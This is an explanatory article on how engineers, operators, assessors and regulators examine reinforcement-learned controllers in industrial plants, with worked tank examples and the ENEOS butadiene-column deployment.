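# Human supervision of learned controllers in industrial plants: who checks them, and at what stages

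## What is a learned controller, and what else protects the plant?

Process control is the branch of engineering that keeps the temperatures, pressures, flows and levels in an industrial plant close to chosen values, called setpoints. Sensors measure the process, a controller works out a response, and a valve, pump or heater carries it out. The control law is the rule that turns measurements into actions. Engineers have traditionally written this rule themselves, but in a learned controller it comes from training on recorded data or in a simulator. The learned rule is usually a neural network, which is a long chain of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions with coefficients set during training.

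Most learned controllers have never run real equipment. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, found very few studies that had deployed one in an industrial energy system; the rest used only simulation. A few do control real processes, including one that adjusts distillation valves at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan. Such a plant already has people and equipment to catch bad control, but the people developed their habits and procedures around controllers that an engineer could read.

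### One tank, three controllers

A single tank is enough to show the difference. Liquid arrives from an upstream unit at a varying rate and leaves through an outlet valve. The tank has a cross-section of 2 m² and a normal level of 2.0 m. An alarm sounds in the control room at 2.6 m, and an automatic trip cuts off the feed at 3.0 m. If $A$ is the cross-section and $h$ the level, then

$$A\,\frac{dh}{dt} = q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}}.$$

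In the worst case, the inflow exceeds the outflow by 0.004 m³/s, and the level rises by 0.002 m every second. Starting from 2.0 m, it reaches the alarm after 300 seconds and the trip 200 seconds later. A control law for this tank is any rule that calculates the outlet valve's opening from the level and any other sensor readings.

Most controllers in the chemical industry are PID controllers (proportional, integral, derivative), according to Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*. Write $e$ for the error, the level minus 2.0 m, and $u$ for the valve opening:

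$$u = u_0 + K_P\,e + K_I\int e\,dt + K_D\,\frac{de}{dt}.$$

Here $u_0$ is the opening that balances the flows on an ordinary day. The proportional term responds to the present error and the derivative term to how fast it is changing. The integral term adds up past error, so it keeps moving the valve while any offset remains. Suppose that $u_0$ is 50%, that the proportional, integral and derivative gains are 50, 0.1 and 1,000 (in percentage points, metres and seconds), and that the level has climbed steadily from 2.0 to 2.2 m in 200 seconds. The terms add 10, 2 and 1 points, so the valve goes to 63%. Anyone can do that sum on paper, and because the formula holds at every level, an engineer who sees three positive gains knows that a higher level calls for a wider opening, everything else being equal. The formula does not include the 2.6 m limit. A PID controller keeps the level within limits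 only indirectly, through good tuning, and PID theory assumes a roughly linear process.

Model predictive control (MPC) puts the limits into the calculation. Every few seconds a computer takes the measured level, simulates the next $N$ steps with a model of the tank, and searches for the sequence of valve openings with the lowest cost:

$$\min_{u}\ \sum_{k}\,(h_k-2)^2+\lambda\,(u_k-u_{k-1})^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad h_{k+1}=h_k+\frac{\Delta t}{A}\big(q_{\text{in}}-q_{\text{out}}(u_k)\big),\qquad h_k\le 2.5.$$

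The computer applies only the first opening, then measures and solves again. When the level is 2.4 m and net inflow is at its largest, the model predicts that the level will rise 0.02 m per ten-second step. It would reach the 2.5 m limit in five steps, so the valve opens before then.

In this case there is no formula to read for the valve opening, but an engineer can still read the model, the cost and the limit, compare each with the real tank, and look at the planned levels before they occur. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) count this as a strength in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both methods, because a physical model helps people explain what the process does and makes limits easy to state. But any guarantee holds only for the model. If sludge half blocks the outlet and nobody updates the model, the planned levels will be wrong.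 For complicated non-linear plants, the solver may also fail to return a usable answer in time.

The third controller learns by trial and error. Its developer writes a reward, say minus the squared distance from 2.0 m, minus a small charge for moving the valve, minus a large penalty for any time above 2.6 m. A simulated tank then runs through many episodes while an algorithm adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$, the network that maps measurements to a valve opening. Each adjustment goes in the direction that raises the expected total reward $J$:

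$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta).$$

Developers in the chemical industry typically train learned controllers on a simulation model rather than on the plant, for safety reasons, as *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) notes. This lets them use a far more complicated model than a model predictive control (MPC) solver could handle in real time, and the trained network computes its answer in a short, predictable time.

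After training, only the network goes to the plant, so the developer's penalty above 2.6 m affects the controller only through the parameters it helped shape. That influence can be weak. Brandner and Lucia trained 288 networks to directly set the feed and cooling of a simulated polymerisation reactor. Only 58 finished all 50 test batches, and only two of those broke the process limits in fewer than 5% of the states they passed through. The best still broke them in 1.54%. A penalty in the reward is clearly not equivalent to a constraint in the control law, although the experiment covered only one difficult reactor and two training algorithms, and more tuning might have helped.

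### Why nobody can review the network line by line

One of the network designs that Brandner and Lucia tried has two hidden layers of 50 units. With four inputs from the tank (level, previous level, inflow, current valve opening) and one output, such a network has 2,851 parameters, while the PID controller has three gains and a base opening. Industrial networks can be much larger. The developer can print every parameter, but the network is still hard to understand. *Human-Readable Programs as Actors of Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Critic-Moderated Evolution* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2024) attributes this difficulty to the number of operations and to "seemingly-arbitrary numbers".

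A line of ordinary control code, such as "if the level exceeds 3.0 m, close the feed valve", can be understood by itself. In the network, no single parameter represents the tank's area or a limit, and each parameter's effect depends on nearly all the others. An engineer could calculate the valve opening at 2.2 m by hand, but the result would not guarantee anything about the opening at 2.3 m.

What the engineer can do is treat the network as an object to experiment on. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, did so with a learned controller for industrial air compressors. They began by feeding it states they had made up, many of them extreme, such as several pressures combined with a steadily rising demand forecast, and checked whether the compressors switched on where physics suggests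 they should. For the tank this would mean stepping the level from 1.5 to 3.0 m and plotting the valve opening. They then computed the sensitivity of the output to each input $s_j$, averaged over $N$ sampled states:

$$G_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(s_i)}{\partial s_j}\right|.$$

Finally, they used SHAP, a method from cooperative game theory that splits each output into contributions from each input. Pressure and the demand forecast dominated the decisions, which is plausible for compressed air.

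These checks are useful but have limits. The sensitivity score averages absolute values, so for the tank it would show that the level matters a great deal, but not whether a rising level opens or closes the valve. Plots of the SHAP values against the level can show the direction. An average can also hide one bad region among many good ones. The compressor network includes a memory component, so its output can depend on recent history, which made-up static states do not reproduce. Bezold and colleagues want more research on rare and adversarial conditions before anyone fully endorses such controllers for safety-critical systems.

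Another answer is to make the learned part readable from the start. Deproost and colleagues trained a short program in place of a network, but they tested it only on a toy task in which a point moves across a square towards a goal. Brandner and Lucia stayed closer to plant practice by keeping the reactor's written operating recipe and its PI controllers (PID without the derivative term) and letting a network choose only the 14 numbers in them: ramp slopes, temperature setpoints, gains. In simulation, batches finished on average more than an hour sooner than with the hand-tuned recipe, and none of the test batches broke a limit. The network is still opaque, but a process engineer can understand each number it picks and confine it to a range.

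### Valves or targets, frozen or still learning

How much an unreadable control law matters depends on what it acts on. In *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (2023), a laboratory experiment with two stacked water tanks, the learned controller set the pump voltage directly every two seconds. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for the Tuning of PI Controllers* (2022) relies more on conventional control, using two PI controllers in what engineers call a cascade. The first turns the level error into a flow target, and the second adjusts the pump speed to meet that target. The learned part only tunes the gains of the first controller.

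The supervisory arrangement lies between these. The learned controller sets targets, and conventional control loops track them. Lademann and colleagues describe one such arrangement in a research factory in Germany. Every 180 seconds, the learned controller switches two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store on or off and selects their setpoints. Existing code in a programmable logic controller (PLC), the small industrial computer that runs local control, still sequences the pumps and valves. If the temperature in a buffer tank leaves its permitted band, 45 to 85 °C in production mode, the old rule-based controller takes over until the temperature returns to that band.

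On the example tank, a supervisory controller might choose a level target between 1.8 and 2.2 m and leave the valve to a PID loop. The engineer can read the loop and enforce the range, but cannot read the rule that picks the target. Some practitioners doubt that learned controllers should go further and control the valve directly. The IEEE Control Systems Society's *A Practitioner’s Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Process Control Applications*, a talk abstract with references up to 2022, lists among its requirements that a controller be stable and "offset-free", which here means that the level settles at exactly 2.0 m. It concludes that reinforcement learning is unlikely to replace PID or MPC but could tune controllers, advise operators during upsets and manage plant-wide disturbances such as changes in the weather.

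Learned controllers also differ in whether they keep learning while they run. The parameters of a frozen controller do not change during operation, so a test from March still describes its control law in June, although the plant may have changed. As equipment wears or the site adds components, somebody may have to revise the simulator and train the controller again. If the controller keeps learning, every update produces a slightly different control law, which earlier tests did not cover. Lademann and colleagues consider learning on the running system feasible for their factory but leave it to future work, since it needs safe ways to explore and much better use of scarce data.

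### The layers around the controller

Well-run plants do not rely on the controller alone. HSE, the British safety regulator, calls the ordinary control layer the basic process control system (BPCS). In a large plant it usually runs on a distributed control system (DCS), the computers and screens through which operators see and adjust the process. HSE observes that companies normally design this layer to maximise production rather than to prevent accidents, and that accidents often result from its failure. A learned controller that moves valves or setpoints is part of this layer.

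Other layers stand behind it. In ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, a paper from a manufacturer of control equipment, the order runs from process design and normal control through operator intervention and automatic shutdown to relief devices, containment walls and emergency response. For the tank, with the largest net inflow and a controller that does nothing to stop it, the sequence looks like this:

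| Layer | What it does on the tank | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | Holds the level near 2.0 m | Continuously |
| Alarm and operator | Sounds at 2.6 m; the operator cuts the feed by hand | After 300 s |
| Safety instrumented system (SIS) | Shuts the feed at 3.0 m | After 500 s |
| Overflow or relief device | Carries the excess away if the trip fails | Later |
| Containment wall | Holds what has spilled | Later still |

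The operator has 200 seconds between alarm and trip. HSE's *Control systems* guidance puts the chance that an operator fails to take the correct action at typically one in ten, even in a well-designed system, and at one in a hundred with exceptional care over alarms and training. The safety instrumented system (SIS) performs the trip, and standards grade its required reliability from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. Unlike a trip, an interlock blocks a dangerous command before it takes effect, such as an order to open the feed while the outlet is locked shut, whether the order comes from a person or a computer. Some plants also add a safety filter, which is software that checks each of the learned controller's actions before it reaches the valve.

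This kind of protection depends on being independent of the controller. If the level transmitter sticks at 2.0 m, a controller that relies on it leaves the valve roughly where it was while the tank fills, and an alarm wired to the same transmitter does not sound. A trip with its own sensor still works. It works equally well whether the controller is a PID loop or a neural network, which is the best argument for accepting an unreadable control law in the ordinary control layer.

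The argument has limits, because a controller that drives the level to 3.0 m ten times a year, where its predecessor did so once, gives the trip ten chances to fail instead of one. HSE therefore expects designers to consider how, and how often, the ordinary controls fail wherever those failures put extra demands on the safety system. An engineer can write a reasonably full list of failures for a PID loop, such as a dead sensor, a jammed valve or a wrong gain, but nobody can complete such a list for a neural network by reading it.

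The outer layers also don't respond to control that is poor but not dangerous. The tank's level could swing between 1.5 and 2.5 m all day without triggering any of them. In a three-day run at the German factory, the learned controller fell short of the target supply temperature by 3.5 K, compared with 1.1 K for the rule-based one, and heat and power cost 8.6 cents per kWh instead of 8.3. In simulation, the learned controller had done better on both measures. The two real runs started from different conditions, so the comparison is rough, but a temperature limit on a buffer tank would not have detected the difference.

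### The people who may check

Responsibility for all this is spread over several organisations. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber-security agencies, tell plant owners in joint guidance to agree on roles with the maker of the AI system, the supplier of the control equipment and any integrator. Five kinds of checker matter most:

- The vendor or developer chose the reward, the simulator and the training procedure, and holds the parameters.
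- The process engineer knows how the tank ought to behave, decides which measurements and limits the controller gets, and can try out chosen inputs if the vendor gives access.
- The control-room operator watches levels and valve positions, answers alarms and, in most arrangements, can switch the controller off.
- The independent safety assessor judges the protection. In HSE's description, a functional safety assessment concerns what the SIS achieves, so a controller in the ordinary layer comes in mainly as a source of demands on it.
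- The regulator or certification body works largely from documents, such as the safety report of a major-hazard site or the test evidence for a piece of equipment.

Examining a learned law means finding out what the controller would do in states the plant has not yet been in. This can be done by probing the law, by mathematical proof, or by reading a version of it that a person can follow. A successful test of the trip at 3.0 m does not show what the controller would do in those states, and neither does an uneventful shift spent watching the level trend. Which of these people examine the law itself, at what stage, and which examine only what surrounds it?

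## What is checked before the controller reaches the plant?

Most direct examination of the control law happens before it reaches the plant, when a bad result wastes only computing time. The vendor and the plant's process engineer do most of this work. They choose the problem, define good control, review the hazards, compare the simulator with plant records, study the trained network and finally run it on the real control hardware.

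### Choosing the problem

The process engineer and the unit's operators first ask whether ordinary control has left a problem unsolved. Many practitioners expect that it hasn't. In a talk for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, *A Practitioner’s Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Badgwell and Bartusiak gave the method only a supporting role beside PID and MPC, and published comparisons mostly support that. Where a good process model exists, MPC did better in most of the studies that Reiter and colleagues surveyed, by less than 4% of cost in two cases and 16% in another. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) compared PID, MPC and a reinforcement-learning controller. MPC with constraints did best, and a PID controller with only three parameters to tune also did well. A learned controller that only matches ordinary control does not justify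 the extra checks it needs.

Advocates usually accept all this and reply that learned control should be used only where conventional control has failed. ENEOS Materials, for example, applied it to a distillation column whose valves operators had been adjusting by hand. Reiter and colleagues found claims that reinforcement learning performs better where models are poor, but those comparisons left out robust control, the conventional methods designed to tolerate model error. The engineer should therefore ask for evidence that conventional control has failed, such as records of loops that operators keep switching to manual and of a serious attempt to retune them. If the real cause is a sticking valve, replacing the controller with a neural network won't fix it.

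*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes many approaches that add learning to a PID controller instead of replacing it. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a simulation study from Liveline Technologies, Gu (2026) used learning to find good parameters, then set them in an ordinary PID controller.

### Objective and constraints

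The vendor writes the reward, but the priorities in it are the plant's. A wrong weight in the reward can do a lot of damage without producing an error message, as in the example tank.

Suppose that a pump now empties the tank, and that the inflow alternates every 1,000 seconds between 0.008 and 0.012 m³/s. The pump works mostly against pipe friction, so its power rises roughly with the cube of the flow: $P = 2\,(q_{\text{out}}/0.010)^3$ kilowatts. The vendor wants a steady level and a low electricity bill, and writes

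$$r = -(h-2)^2 - w\,P,$$

plus the large penalty above 2.6 m, which never comes into play here. Because of the cube, pumping steadily at 0.010 m³/s takes 2.00 kW, while following the inflow up and down takes 2.24 kW on average. Steady pumping saves electricity and lets the level swing.

Let $a$ be the share of each inflow change that the controller passes on to the pump. With the swings centred on 2.0 m, the average reward is $-(1-a)^2/12 - w(2+0.24a^2)$, which is highest at $a = 1/(1+2.88w)$. The weight then determines how the tank runs:

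| Weight $w$ | Share passed to the pump | Range of the level | Mean power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97% | 1.99–2.01 m | 2.23 kW |
| 0.1 | 78% | 1.89–2.11 m | 2.14 kW |
| 1 | 26% | 1.63–2.37 m | 2.02 kW |
| 10 | 3% | 1.52–2.48 m | 2.00 kW |

A weight of 1 looks neutral, but it makes half a metre of level error cost the same as a quarter of a kilowatt. The best controller under that weight scores −2.06, against −2.24 for one that holds the level at exactly 2.0 m, and it uses 10% less electricity. It also lets the level climb to 2.37 m twice an hour or so. If the worst surge arrives at that moment, the alarm sounds after 115 seconds instead of 300. (On a buffer tank meant to smooth the flow to the next unit, the same behaviour would be good control. The score cannot settle which kind of tank this is.)

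An engineer can find the mistake from two plots, without seeing the network's parameters. For the first, the engineer fixes the level at 2.0 m, sweeps the inflow from 0.008 to 0.012 m³/s, and plots the pump flow that the network outputs. A controller that holds the level gives a line with a slope near 1, but this one gives a slope of about 0.26. The second plot shows a simulated step in the inflow from its low value to its high one. The pump flow rises only from 0.0095 to 0.0105 m³/s, and the level rises 0.74 m before the inflow drops again.

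Catching the error on paper, by converting each penalty into the units of another, takes even less effort. Lademann and colleagues report that in the German heating network, the designers left the monetary costs unweighted and scaled only the terms without a price, such as temperature deviations and extra starts, using the existing rule-based controller as the reference. An operator can then question whether one more start of a particular engine is worth the number of cents assigned to it.

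Missing terms in a reward formula are harder to notice than wrong weights. The reward for the air compressors that Bezold and colleagues studied penalizes electricity use, pressure above a reference value and excessive switching. The published formula contains no penalty for pressure that is too low, so on its own it would be highest with every compressor off. The trained controller does raise output when pressure falls, which suggests that something in the simulation outside the formula keeps it from turning every compressor off, and a reviewer should ask what that is.

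The reward may also change after the review. appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (2025), a promotional account, describes a controller whose reward the operator can adjust "on the fly", even after training. If this works as described, whoever is on shift can change a reward that the vendor and the process engineer had examined together, and the response plots need redoing after each adjustment.

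### Hazard review

The process engineer does the hazard review with operators and safety specialists, and the vendor usually attends to answer questions. In the common method, HAZOP (hazard and operability study), the team goes through the plant section by section and asks what could cause more flow, less flow or no flow, and what would happen next. No list of a neural network's failures can be complete, so the cautious assumption is that the network may send any command the interface accepts, at the worst possible time.

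For the tank, this assumption leads to a design decision. If the network can stop the pump while the inflow is 0.012 m³/s, the level rises 6 mm every second. The alarm sounds after 100 seconds and the trip acts 67 seconds later, which leaves an operator little chance to respond. If a line of ordinary code, which the team can check by reading it, keeps the pump flow at 0.008 m³/s or more, the largest net inflow is 0.004 m³/s, and the operator gets the original 200 seconds between alarm and trip.

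The heating network's learned controller has restrictions of this kind. It can only switch each heat producer off or run it at one of two preset temperatures, and a mask blocks any command that would stop a combined heat and power unit before it has run for three hours. Lademann and colleagues note that narrowing the choice of actions makes operation steadier but may exclude the best solution.

### Validating the simulator

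Any error in the simulator can end up in the control law. The standard check is a replay, in which the vendor feeds the simulator recorded inflows and commands from a period not used to tune it, then compares the simulated levels and temperatures with the measured ones. The process engineer is a better person than the vendor to choose the periods, because the periods should include start-ups, cold weeks and product changes as well as quiet days.

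Small errors in the simulation affect some controllers more than others. Suppose the tank's pump has worn and delivers 5% less than the simulated one. With an inflow of 0.010 m³/s, the controller must now request about 0.0105 m³/s to keep the level constant. A PID controller's integral term raises the request to that rate and returns the level to 2.0 m. A network with no memory of past errors requests more only while the level is too high. If it adds 0.001 m³/s for every 0.1 m of error, the level settles 5 cm too high. At a tenth of that response, it settles 53 cm too high, just under the alarm.

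A good replay can mislead for two further reasons. The records normally come from the old controller, and the new one may take the plant into states that the old one avoided. Training also favours any behaviour that raises the simulated reward, even if it does so only because the simulator is wrong.

The heating network is the best-documented case. It has to supply water at 70 °C when the factory is producing and at 55 °C when it is only heating the building. The team built a simulator from physical component models and the existing control code, calibrated it with plant data, and trained the controller on simulated weeks. Over a two-day validation period, the simulator's totals were off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Several calibrated parameters ended up at the limits of their permitted ranges, which usually means they are compensating for an error elsewhere. The simulated temperature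 at a particular hour can also be wrong even when the totals agree.

The results in simulation and on the plant were as follows:

| Measure | Simulation, rule-based | Simulation, learned | Plant, rule-based | Plant, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Supply temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
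| Runtime measure for wear (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (g/kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

The learned controller had an 18% cost advantage over 90 simulated days but a disadvantage of almost 4% over three real days. It remained slightly better only on emissions. The real runs were short and only roughly comparable, so the exact size of the shortfall is uncertain.

Part of the trouble was already visible in simulation, where the learned controller kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging and never started the second heat and power unit. It did the same on the real plant. Anyone who looked at a week of simulated trends could have asked why an expensive machine was idle. Lademann and colleagues blame missing forecasts, the reward weights combined with delayed payoffs, and the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks each later reward. The controller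 makes a decision every 180 seconds, or 480 times a day. With a factor of 0.99 (an illustrative value), a saving one day ahead counts for less than 1% of its value, while with 0.999 it counts for 62%. A heat store makes money by letting the plant wait for a better electricity price, so the discount factor can determine whether the controller uses it sensibly.

Their list of challenges goes well beyond the simulator. Three temperature sensors cannot show exactly how full a layered heat store is. Manufacturers often do not disclose the logic inside their equipment, so a modeller has to guess it. Cost and security of supply conflict, and security of supply has no price. Demand forecasts are uncertain, and nobody analysed whether 180 seconds was a suitable control interval. Operators may also distrust a controller that behaves differently from those they are used to, even when it performs well.

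The group's data release, *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, contains demand, prices and operating modes at one-minute resolution from August 2024 to December 2025, along with experiment results. Someone who did not build the controller can therefore test it in simulation on other months.

### Reviewing what the network has learned

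After training, the vendor and the process engineer can study the network itself. The December 2025 compressor study by Bezold and colleagues is an example of a thorough review. The system, which supplied a tool factory, had three 30 kW compressors, two variable-speed and one fixed-speed, and about 5 m³ of storage. The data came from two weeks of measurements at five-second intervals.

For the response plots, the researchers fixed the pressure at five values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar and swept the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. With one compressor, the requested output rose smoothly. With three, it jumped at the points where another machine would have to start, much as a human scheduler would do it. All the pressures were close to or above the system's limit of 8 bar, so these plots show little about the controller's behavior at low pressure. The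 researchers examined low pressure separately by breaking down individual decisions at minimum, normal and maximum pressure under low, medium and high demand. The pressure reading raised the requested output at minimum pressure and lowered it at maximum pressure.

As a control, SHAP was also applied to a network that had completed only five rounds of training. SHAP ranked a compressor's own load level as that network's most important input, ahead of pressure and the demand forecast. The method can therefore expose a controller that has learned very little, but it is less clear that it would expose one that works well across nearly all of its operating range and badly in a small part of it. For one setup, the two importance measures disagreed on whether the first compressor's load mattered more than the next demand forecast.

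The study reports an energy saving of about 4% over the installed controller. This figure comes from a simulation of one representative day using recorded factory demand, and the learned controller never ran the live compressors. Measurements from the factory also supplied the simulator's parameters, and the paper gives no error figure for the simulator. In the heating network, energy totals were off by 5 to 6%, and results later fell short of expectations by much more. The simulated saving therefore justifies a trial but does not establish that the controller would save energy in the plant.

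### Formal verification

Plots and simulated runs cover only the states that somebody tried. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that industry widely uses sampling because it can handle large systems, but sampling gives no formal guarantee. Formal verification aims to provide one by proving that a limit holds for every state in a stated region, under a stated model of the plant.

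For the tank, with a decision every ten seconds and $\pi_\theta$ as the pump flow the network requests, an engineer might want to prove that

$$1.4 \;\le\; h + 5\,\big(q_{\text{in}} - \pi_\theta(h, q_{\text{in}})\big) \;\le\; 2.6$$

for every level $h$ from 1.4 to 2.6 m and every inflow from 0.008 to 0.012 m³/s. The middle expression is the level ten seconds later. If the inequality holds throughout the region, a level that starts inside it is still inside after one step, and so after the next, for as long as the inflow stays in its range and the pump behaves like the model. No number of simulated runs can establish that, because there are infinitely many starting points.

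Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how current software attempts such proofs. It replaces each non-linear step with straight lines that lie above and below it, then carries these bounds through the whole calculation. For example, one common network unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged. For inputs $z$ between −1 and 1, its output lies between zero and the line $(z+1)/2$. At $z=0$ the upper line gives 0.5 although the true output is 0, and many such gaps can make the final bound too loose to prove anything. The software then splits the region. If the split falls at $z=0$, the unit is exactly a straight line on each side and the gap disappears. The process ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout, and a timeout leaves the question open.

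As of September 2026, the best verification tools are fast on small problems but fail on some larger ones. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) verified a controller for the orientation of a rotating body, with six state variables and a network of three hidden layers of 64 units (about 9,000 parameters). Their tool took 3.5 seconds to prove that the body avoids a set of unsafe states for 30 time steps. None of the six tools they compared could certify either a quadcopter with twelve state variables and a network of the same size, or a docking spacecraft with four state variables but wider network layers.

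Industrial plants are hard to verify for several reasons. Dividing each variable's range into ten pieces gives a million boxes for six variables and a trillion for twelve, and a distillation column can need dozens of variables. The bounds also loosen with each simulated step. Those 30 steps covered three seconds of motion, whereas one simulated week of the heating network contains 3,360 decisions. Larger neural networks loosen the bounds further, and *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit for this kind of analysis at hundreds of neurons. The paper's workaround, in robotics, is to have a large unverified network propose a path and a small verified controller follow it, which resembles the supervisory arrangement in a plant.

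A proof also holds only for the plant model it uses. If the tank's network requests a pump rate exactly equal to the inflow at 2.6 m, the inequality holds, but if the pump delivers 5% less than requested, the level will pass the limit. The engineer can account for wear by letting pump delivery range from 90 to 100% of the request, which adds one more variable to split. A verification specialist can run the software, but someone who knows the plant has to supply the region, the limit and the allowance for wear.

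### Hardware-in-the-loop tests

In the last check before the plant, the integrator connects the real control hardware to a simulated process. The network receives its measurements through the same cables, signal conversions and delays as it will in service. This catches errors outside the control law. Suppose the level transmitter covers 0 to 4 m and someone has configured the interface for 0 to 5 m. A true level of 2.0 m then reaches the network as 2.5 m, and the controller starts to drain the tank even though its control law is correct.

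The integrator can also pull out a cable, freeze a reading or restart the computer, and watch whether the fallback controller takes over. A network with a memory component, like the one for the compressors, needs a separate restart test because its memory is empty for the first few minutes. In the heating network, a tester would want to check whether the learned controller and its rule-based fallback can keep switching control every few minutes. Neither the compressor study nor the heating-network study describes a test of this kind. The controller is still connected to the simulator, so these tests will not reveal a problem that the simulator omits, such as a worn pump, either.

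## How is control handed over from operators to the learned controller?

The last tests have to happen on the plant itself, and operators usually hand over control in two steps. In advisory mode, the controller displays a valve position or setpoint and an operator decides whether to enter it. Engineers call this having a human in the loop. In closed-loop mode, the controller's output goes straight to the plant, while a person watches and can switch the controller off (a human on the loop).

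### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, distils butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, out of a mixture of hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column has to stay near a chosen level, or product quality suffers. The column should also use as much waste heat as possible, because steam is expensive. Rain or snow can suddenly disturb the column. Until 2022, operators managed this by adjusting two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

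Plant staff had tried to automate the column's valves with ordinary control loops and with advanced process control, a layer above the loops that is usually MPC. Neither worked, according to staff interviews in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Conventional control should have failed before a plant tries a learned controller, and the column met that condition. Yokogawa, which makes the plant's DCS, proposed a trial in 2020, and the plant's engineers chose the column for it.

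JSR, a Japanese chemical company, owned the business at the time. A joint release by Yokogawa and JSR (Yokogawa, 2022) lists each company's responsibilities. JSR set the problem, supplied the plant data, judged whether the controller was safe and valid, and worked out the safety arrangements. Yokogawa specified, built and maintained the controller, and both companies worked on connecting it to the DCS. The list includes no outside assessor. Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (2021) lists a reliability assessment by the same two companies under "Optimization of Operation", which may concern this project. But the companies were assessing their own work, and a manager from each had sat on the committee that drafted the government's guidelines for such assessments.

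Yokogawa built a simulator of the column and trained the controller on it by reinforcement learning. Engineers then replayed past operating data to see whether the controller stayed stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. They repeated the test with live data and checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the plant, recounts in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) that they sent the controller back for more training if they found its behaviour hard to explain or the energy benefit unclear. A controller that performed well in simulation could therefore still be rejected because nobody understood why it worked.

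The controller then ran in advisory mode for six months. Operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system. The plant let the controller apply its outputs directly only after this period. Rule-based limits restricted what the controller could do, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop it and return to ordinary operation. The companies had also planned how they would respond to a malfunction.

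The first closed-loop run lasted 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. Sakura reports no manual takeover and no off-spec product. After a maintenance shutdown, the controller went back into service, and by March 2023 it had run for almost a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023), in another joint release, reported that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control, counting only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted the controller. In 2026, Sakura said it had been in routine use for more than four years without any problem related to the model.

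All these figures come from the plant's owner and the vendor. The 2026 article, which Yokogawa sponsored, reports a talk at the company's own user conference. The figures may still be right, and a company that ships the product has good reason to notice when quality slips. But nobody outside the project has published the level trends, the alarm log or a count of operator interventions.

The accounts also differ on whether the controller changed after the shutdown. According to the 2023 release, "the same AI control model" remained in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. In the staff interviews, a new and more stable version started up in April 2022, after the shutdown. Perhaps the new version was introduced first and stayed in use through a later modification to the plant. If the controller did change in April 2022, the 840 hours were run under a different control law from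 the years since then.

### What six months of advice can test

Advisory mode exposes the controller to a real column, with real sensors and weather, while a person can still refuse a bad action. If the operators kept to one adjustment every 15 minutes, day and night, they saw about 17,500 recommendations in six months, covering more real situations than any hazard review or set of response plots.

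Operators filtered the controller's actions during those months, so the column's behaviour is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose that one recommendation in 500 is bad, that this produces 35 bad recommendations, and that operators catch nine out of ten of them. Three or four would reach the column, compared with all 35 once the loop closes. The log of refusals is therefore better evidence than a smooth level trend, provided that operators record why they refused. Neither company has given the number of refusals at Yokkaichi.

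Typing also takes time, which can make a good controller look bad. Take the example tank with a steady inflow of 0.010 m³/s and a network that adds 0.001 m³/s to the pump flow for every 0.1 m of excess level. If an operator enters a new pump flow every $T$ seconds, each entry multiplies the level error by

$$1-\frac{T}{200}.$$

In advisory mode, operators enter the controller's recommendations by hand. If they make an entry every 100 seconds, a level that is 5 cm too high is 2.5 cm too high at the next entry and soon settles. With ten minutes between entries, the pump removes too much liquid before anyone corrects it, and the level ends up 10 cm too low, then 20 cm too high. The same control law works smoothly in closed loop, with a decision every ten seconds. Hand entry was probably fast enough at Yokkaichi, where operators had managed with 15-minute adjustments for years. On a faster process,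 advisory mode would mostly test how quickly operators can enter the recommendations.

An operator's approval is good evidence against gross errors, but poor evidence that an unfamiliar action is right. Staff at Yokkaichi said that the controller sometimes moved the valves in ways no human would think of, partly because it could move both at once. An operator who judges each recommendation by habit will refuse some of the best ones and accept a familiar mistake. To tell whether an unfamiliar action was right, the engineer needs to see what the column did afterwards.

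### Taking control back

During the 35-day run, operators phoned one of the plant's managers several times to ask whether it was OK to stop the controller. They were nervous about valve movements they had not expected. They already had the power to stop the controller, but they asked first, and the run continued.

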